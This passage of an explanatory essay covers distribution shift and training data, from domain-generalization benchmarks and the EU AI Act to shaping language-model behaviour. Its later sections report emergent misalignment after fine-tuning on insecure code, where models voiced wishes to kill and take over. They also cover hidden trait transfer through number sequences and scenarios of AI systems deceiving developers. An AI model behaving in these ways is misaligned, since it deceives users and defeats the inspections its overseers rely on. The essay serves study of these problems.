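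| 1,875 regional calls with panel labels at £8 | 1,875 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 11.1% |

The smallest dataset is the best purchase, because it closes both gaps.

The calculation assumes that the new calls are about as hard to learn from as the old ones and that the purchases close the gaps completely. The practice can test these assumptions before spending its whole budget. The formula predicts an error of 15% with 500 regional calls, which cost £4,000. If the program does much worse than that on the fresh calls, something else is wrong.

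Once the practice has paid for all 1,875 calls, about 4 of the remaining 11 points come from having so few records. That shortage is now the main limit, so it makes sense to try a learner that does well on small tables, such as TabPFN. With other invented numbers, the learner could have been the best thing to spend on first.

None of the checks can show that the practice is predicting the wrong thing, because the panel answers whatever question the practice gives it.

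### Training methods instead of new cases

Regional calls cost money, so the practice might prefer a training method that improves results in the region using the records it already has. Researchers have developed many such methods, mostly for training data from several sources, such as different hospitals. These methods are designed to find patterns that hold in all the sources, which may also hold in a new one. CORAL, for example, adds a penalty to the loss when the averages and correlations of the learned features differ between sources.

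*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which pools the examples from all the sources. Its testbed, DomainBed, gave every method the same seven image collections and the same number of tuning attempts. The comparison required training 45,900 networks. On pictures from sources the networks had never seen, ordinary training was right 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the best special method, CORAL, and 65.5% for the worst.

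How Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the training settings mattered more than which training method they used. Ordinary training scored 67.0% when they chose settings using held-out pictures from the training sources, but 63.8% when they chose by leaving out one source at a time. They also tried choosing settings with pictures from the test source, which a developer normally couldn't do. No special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of these three approaches.

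Their ordinary training even beat the best results that earlier papers had reported for special methods on four of the collections. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, compared with the earlier best of 65.5%. They credit a larger network, careful tuning, and training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures. So at least part of the apparent progress came from comparing new methods with a weak baseline. They accept that some special methods might also improve with the same care. But they wonder why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when the easiest solution would be to collect and label a few cartoons.

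Koh and colleagues got similar results on the more realistic shifts in WILDS. At a new hospital, a program that finds tumours in tissue slides was right 70.3% of the time after ordinary training, and between 59.5% and 68.4% of the time after training with three special methods. They chose datasets on which ordinary training did badly after a shift, so their results do not show how often shifts cause harm. They also found real shifts that made little difference.

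Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with ordinary training and eight special methods. Both studies also measured what happens when the training data include cases from the target, the source used for testing. In the table, the figures for cells and satellites come from WILDS:

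| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Training with target cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered genes, from pictures of cells | 29.9% | 28.4% | 39.8% |
| Land use from satellite pictures, worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 48.6% |
| Actions in kitchens, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions of people, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
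| Positive or negative opinions in video clips | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The special methods gained 8 points for motors and 5 for kitchens, so Dong and colleagues understate the gains when they call them marginal. But the table shows the best of eight methods, picked after the results were in. The best method for kitchens was the worst for motors, so a developer would not have known which one to choose. In all six tasks, target cases raised the score by more than any special method did. In WILDS, target cases replaced other training examples, so the gain did not come from having more data.

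Recent papers disagree about how well ordinary training still does on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a finding that ordinary training with further tuning beats all the recent methods. But *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits the best results to two newer methods, MIRO and SWAD, the latter of which looks for parameter values where small changes hardly affect the loss. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) agrees that many special methods do not consistently beat ordinary training, but adds that combining several models often helps substantially. So some algorithmic changes do make classifiers more robust, though those with the best record are fairly general improvements.

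### More pictures or different pictures

A model can do better on a changed test just because it is a better model overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness:

```
effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test
                       − accuracy expected from the score on the original test
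```

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to 78 ordinary ImageNet models. If ordinary models that score 80% on the original test score about 68% on the changed one, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. These included natural changes, such as ObjectNet and the rebuilt ImageNet test, and artificial ones, such as blur and noise. Eighty-six of the models used methods designed to make them robust. Many of these methods worked on the artificial changes but gave little or no consistent improvement on the natural ones.

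Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best such model cut the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test from 8.6 points to 7.5, and another, trained on 300 million pictures, showed no gain in effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, they found that more pictures of the same kind improved accuracy but not effective robustness. Several special training methods gave large gains on one kind of shift, to paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects. Taori and colleagues also expect that closing the remaining gaps will take new algorithms.

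A year later, OpenAI's CLIP did much better. On the rebuilt ImageNet test it lost about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. CLIP differed from them in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes separately:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
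|---|---|---|
| A larger training set | Earlier experiments with random fractions of a dataset | None |
| Learning from captions | 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with either their original Flickr captions or their class labels | None |
| The wording of category names during testing | More than 100 combinations of wordings | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| CLIP's loss, which pulls matching pairs together | Similar losses on ImageNet pictures | Little or none |
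| A different selection of pictures | Training on a large Flickr collection with almost no use of language | Close to that of CLIP trained on the same collection |

The Flickr experiment is the most informative. The researchers first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then gave it class labels by searching the captions for category names, which worked for only 11% of the pictures. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP, and their effective robustness was similar. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions matter only indirectly, by letting developers use a wide range of pictures without paying anyone to label them.

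This still doesn't explain which feature of the pictures helped. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, suspected that CLIP could recognise drawings and paintings because its training data contained so many. At least 16 million of the 200 million web pictures they examined were drawings, paintings or similar images. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on the same number of randomly chosen web pictures. The model trained on photographs classified 17.8% of drawings and paintings correctly, compared with 39.6% for the other model. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with drawings and paintings raised the first model's score to 40.8%, while its score on photographs fell by less than one point.

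These results support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the data made the difference. They also make CLIP look less impressive, since much of its apparent ability to handle new kinds of pictures came from having trained on those kinds. But on photographs with unusual views or settings, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as the others.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* takes this work as a reason to look for better algorithms instead of just more data. That makes sense when nobody can collect the new cases in advance, as with next year's borrowers in Hand's argument about lending. When developers can collect them, as the practice can, doing so is usually safer.

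### When the groups are known

Special methods that use information about groups within the training data do bring large gains, but they suit a different kind of shift, in which a group that is rare in training becomes more common or more important in use.

The standard example is Waterbirds, a collection of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. The four combinations of bird and background are called groups, and the smallest has only 56 training pictures. Researchers judge a classifier by its accuracy on its worst group.

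Group DRO is a method that gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that it does not help large networks by itself. Such networks can fit every training example, so no group has a high loss by the end. With stronger limits on how closely the network fits the data, the method raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points.

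In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found a method that takes less computation. They noticed that networks trained in the ordinary way had learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy on the worst group rose from about 74% to 94%. The network had the right features, but its last layer, which combines them into an answer, gave too much weight to the background. So they retrained only the last layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group.

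The table gives accuracy on the worst group. "Balanced subset" means ordinary training on equal numbers from each group, with the surplus thrown away:

| Task | Ordinary training | Balanced subset | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | 74.9% | 89.1% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | 46.9% | 85.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences are related | 65.9% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
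| Toxic comment or not | 55.6% | not reported | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The methods that produce these gains usually lower average accuracy somewhat. Retraining the last layer lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2% for the birds. The toxic comments come from WILDS, where they were the only dataset on which special methods helped much. The worst groups in that dataset are combinations of a label and a mention of, for example, a religion or a gender.

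On the bird and hair tasks, most of the improvement came from discarding data to balance the groups, which could have helped any algorithm. On sentence pairs, however, group DRO added almost 9 points to what balancing achieved, so the algorithm does matter once the group labels exist.

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that almost all methods in this field use those labels, at least to choose settings, so someone has to produce them. As with the hour of the practice's calls, a person first has to suspect that the background misleads the network and then record it, as the radiologist recorded which patients had a chest drain. This can take much less work than collecting a new training set, because a few hundred cases with group labels may be enough. But the labels have to mark the right groups. Balancing the practice's calls by hour will not protect callers who speak poor English.

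Later methods reduce the need for group labels by giving more weight to held-out cases that the network gets wrong. But a network also seems to get cases wrong when they are mislabeled, so a sample of those labels is worth checking first. Retraining the last layer also fails if the network has already discarded the information that layer needs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, got better results on several standard tests by using features from all the layers.

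### Why data problems last

Checking the data often helps a great deal, so it is strange that developers don't do more of it. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google looked into this in a 2021 paper whose title quotes a common complaint, that everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work. They interviewed 53 people building AI systems for uses such as healthcare, farming and lending in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data caused others later.

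Standard scores do not reveal such problems, so dust on a camera lens or a change in how clinics fill in a form may go unnoticed until the system is in use, sometimes years later. By then the team may have to collect the data again or abandon the project.

The interviews also suggest why people neglect the work. New models lead to publications and promotions, while cleaning a dataset rarely does. Courses teach with tidy datasets, so graduates have little practice with messy ones. The people who record the data, such as nurses and farm workers, often do so on top of their normal job, for little or no extra pay and without knowing what the data are for. The 92% figure is a share of the people interviewed, whom the researchers chose from fields where mistakes are costly, so it doesn't show how often data problems cause an AI project to fail.

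The data-centric AI movement proposes to change these habits. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made the term popular in 2021. He suggested that teams keep their model fixed and improve the data step by step, for example by finding examples that labellers disagree on and rewriting the instructions. Ng reported three industrial inspection projects in which one effort went into the model and another into the data:

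| Project | Starting accuracy | Gain from work on the model | Gain from work on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in steel | 76.2% | 0 points | 16.9 points |
| Solar panels | 75.7% | 0.04 points | 3.1 points |
| Surface inspection | 85.1% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

The steel result became the movement's best-known example, but Ng runs a company that sells tools for this approach, and he chose the projects to illustrate his argument. The gain from data also varied about fortyfold across the three projects, so it makes sense to run the checks before deciding where to spend money.

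Another proposal, from *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2018), is that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why people created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses to avoid. With a datasheet for the practice's records, a developer elsewhere could quickly learn that they all date from one winter, rather than finding out the following summer.

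Some evidence suggests that datasheets affect how engineers work. In 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it. The 11 who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and measured what the engineers noticed, not whether their finished models made fewer mistakes.

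### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of this work will become a legal duty under Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose. They must also suit the places and circumstances in which people will use the system.

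Developers must follow suitable practices throughout the process, including design choices, collection, labelling and cleaning. They must state what they assume the data measure, which in effect requires them to consider construct validity. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take steps to correct them. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so what counts as "sufficiently representative" depends on the case.

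As of December 2026, developers do not yet have to comply with Article 10, because the EU amended the Act that summer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for eight listed areas of high-risk use now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For high-risk systems that are part of products already under EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, they start in August 2028. The data governance duties have not changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment mostly postponed them.

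The listed uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency, so a program like the practice's could fall under the Act. Its developer would then have to explain why a nurse's decision is a suitable measure of who needs a doctor, and why calls from one practice in one winter represent a whole region in summer.

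## Shaping a language model's behaviour through its training data

If the practice wanted a language model to talk to callers directly, it could fine-tune a published model, which means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples, here 2,000 transcripts of calls that nurses handled well. Training makes every word the nurses said more probable in its context, so the model would learn their questions and advice without anyone writing down how it should behave. It would also learn anything else the transcripts have in common. If most of the calls date from weeks when the practice was fully booked, the nurses will often have persuaded callers to wait. Many of these transcripts would then fit both "help callers decide what they need" and "talk callers out of coming".

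Underspecification also affects language models, and far more candidate rules can fit their training data because a conversation has many more properties than a yes-or-no answer. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with correct answers, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for unrelated requests too, although the data also fit a rule of writing that way only for maths.

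### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues found a more alarming case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, it expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. (A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want.)

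The best-known figure for the effect, about 20% misaligned answers, is too high because it comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in control experiments that used secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The code in the teaching version was similar, but writing a flaw for a security class is helpful, whereas slipping the same flaw into a program that a stranger will use is deceptive. A check of the code alone would show little difference between the two datasets, so the framing of the examples is as much a part of the design as the answers.

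Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in a dataset of insecure code, then left it out during testing. The models still learned to write insecure code, but most of the broader misalignment disappeared. The same sentence also reduced misalignment from a dataset of answers that cheat on tasks, and from one of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had caused some misalignment despite seeming harmless. A similar sentence that mentioned writing code but not flaws made no difference, so the meaning of the added words matters.

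Their explanation is that the added sentence makes the bad behaviour less surprising to the model. The loss on a flawed line of code is lower from the start, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

The protection is incomplete. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers by using other instructions, such as "You write insecure code". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which the method made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user explicitly asked them to.

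### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is also harder to spot.

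Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number per answer, so it carries much less information than a written example. The researchers therefore suspect that the model already has a representation of the malicious behaviour from pretraining, and that further training doesn't have to build it from scratch.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many components called features. Researchers label each feature by the kind of text that activates it. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

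In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features in four other models back to web text and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that the model switches to an evil character. The researchers used the original model's internal activity, before any fine-tuning, to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure comes from the best-performing layer of each network, so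 it slightly overstates the relationship, but the pattern held in many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning predicts where misalignment will appear.

Format mattered here too. Presenting the same content differently, for example by turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

The two accounts may be compatible. A model told to play a villain is about equally evil on questions that resemble the training data and questions that don't, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning completely changes a model's character. But if fine-tuning strengthens a "toxic persona" feature mainly on questions like the training data, that would produce the pattern Li and Dai's team found. On either account, a developer has to consider what the examples resemble as well as what they contain.

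### When the effect fails to appear

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the 12 others did so in both training runs. Those two were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters each. Three more became misaligned in one of the two runs.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two models, had learned 93% or more of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any measurable misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. With GPT-4o, training far more gently removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss of performance on the task.

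This is evidence that the algorithm matters. The examples were the same at step 8 and at step 40, so the training procedure determined whether the model generalised from them.

Repairs need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but attributes most of it to a difference in answer length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. A model that recovers quickly may therefore have learned little more than to answer at a different length.

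### Removing knowledge before training

Fine-tuning changes a model that has already learned a great deal. Developers can also decide what it learns in the first place. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed from the training data biology text that might help someone build a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main corpus. The milder one used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training, and restored some of them. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

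The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related biology. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that showed no options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than ten times as much training as models with the best earlier safeguards withstood. Filtering caused no observed loss of ability in unrelated subjects and added less than 1% to the computation. But the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if a user supplied one. A safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity blocked this, but no combination of defences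 worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

Filtering whole documents also throws away harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about a 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse on biology than an unfiltered model, with no noticeable loss elsewhere.

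Restoring the missing ability also took about 13 times as much medical text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a standard "unlearning" procedure. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but even the largest was tiny by 2026 standards.

Such a model would be useless to the practice. Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps doctors and vaccine researchers, and filtering cannot settle whose needs should come first.

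### Adding examples of good conduct

A model cannot easily supply facts that are missing from its training data, but it must still act in situations the data never describes, such as one where an AI system is tempted to deceive its users. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing text about AI with adding more of it. They trained four models from scratch and gave them thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one scenario, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers or to the model's own goals.

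The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. They included invented news stories, research papers and fiction about AI systems in such situations. The researchers wrote them to match the scenarios drawn from articles, but wrote none for those drawn from textbooks:

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
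| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The textbook results show that the model did more than memorise answers to particular scenarios. But the added stories and the test share a basic plot, in which an AI system faces a temptation and makes a choice. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do in a long task with real tools.

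The effect persisted after the researchers put all the models through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Oddly, after post-training, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has learned to recognise.

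The average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which the researchers consider minor. But when they added the stories throughout training, the score on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of these drops may be due to chance. The stories did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

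It is unclear how long such effects last under heavier training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that later fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more durable. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results for documents added between pretraining and post-training. In one study the effects persisted through reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning or train their models to reason at length.

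### What inspection can miss

All these projects assume that a person or program can examine a piece of text and tell what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case where this fails. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. It occurred when the two models shared the same starting weights but not when they were initialised independently, so it seemed to be a risk only between closely related models.

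Later work weakens that reassurance. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tried thousands of combinations of small models and training settings. They counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median rise in those runs |
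|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between less closely related models is therefore possible but usually much weaker.

How often the teacher uses each number can pass on part of its preference. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then drew new sequences at random with the same frequencies. The random numbers still passed on 40–92% of the preference in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another. Nobody reading the sequences would notice anything, but a program could compare the frequencies with those from an unbiased teacher, if one were available and the people checking knew to compare frequencies.

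Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so besides reading the text, they need to know which model produced it and what that model learned from.

Harmful text can also escape notice because there is so little of it, yet a few harmful documents can matter even in a very large corpus. As a harmless example of how little text a model may need, Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps of it in English web pages.

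If 1,000 of a billion training documents are harmful, a person who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the harmful ones. A filter that catches 99% of them still leaves ten. Whether ten are enough to do damage depends on what they teach the model, which the filter's accuracy score doesn't measure.

### Understanding the trained network

Fluidity's *Classifying Images* (2025), part of an audio edition of writing by the former AI researcher David Chapman, summarises Chapman's view that safety depends most on understanding how a network performs its task when it runs, rather than how it is trained. The example is image classifiers, and analyses suggest that these networks check for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once. Such a classifier could easily mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard.

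In the Meaningness essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, Chapman complains that a typical AI paper reports what percentage an architecture got correct without testing why. A good experiment has controls that rule out every explanation but one.

This approach could catch differences that inspecting the data cannot reveal. For example, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks had identical training data but differed on pixelated pictures, so finding out why would require examining the networks.

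Some evidence suggests that examining a language model's internals can reveal the effects of its training. The "toxic persona" feature sometimes showed that training was causing misalignment before the model's answers did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits acquired through subliminal learning from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data. But a tool developed on one kind of case can fail on another. Li and Dai's team extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned.

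### Choosing what each example teaches

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, wants to use them during training. Its paper *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Before each update, Goodfire's tools would estimate which features the example is about to strengthen and label them in words. A person, or another model following written principles, could then let the model learn the maths without the pirate style.

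Simply deleting the pirate part of each update fails, because the model still learns the rewarded behaviour in another way. Goodfire says its methods avoid this but so far handle only fairly simple behaviour. Features can also change meaning during training, which would make their labels wrong.

A serious objection is that developers also want to use interpretability to test finished models. If training has optimised a model to score well on these tools, the test may be worthless, just as a test set is once a model has trained on it. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute for training and different, more thorough ones for testing. It admits that this is still hypothetical, and that most current tools rely on some of the same assumptions and so could miss the same problems.

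If it worked, the method could catch an unintended lesson before the model learned it. Someone checking the insecure code, for example, might see that the examples would strengthen deception as well as programming habits. Goodfire describes careful dataset design as guessing at such problems in advance. That is a little unfair, since the teaching control and the "evil assistant" sentence are both data changes that work, though researchers found them only after the harm had appeared. The labels would also have to be informative enough, since nobody could have told from a feature marked "recorder music" that odd tastes could make a model malicious.

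### Writing the rules down

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, among them honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, and retired much of the detailed advice on style. The document now relies more on the model's judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles.

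A written specification can cover situations that appear in no example, and it gives people a standard to check examples against. Testing only whether the insecure programs ran might have let them all through, but a reviewer who asked whether each answer was honest with the user would have stopped at the first hidden flaw.

Developers have to turn a written specification into examples or rewards before it can change a model, and these can be as ambiguous as any others. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites a finding that training a model on documents about a specification before fine-tuning can change what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. The reasons given in a specification may therefore work best as another kind of training data.

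Explaining the nurses' decisions could help a model learn from the practice's 2,000 transcripts. If the model learned that the nurses asked callers to wait because the diary was full, it should offer appointments on a quiet day. The practice would have to test it on calls from quiet days to find out whether it had learned the reason or only how to recite it.
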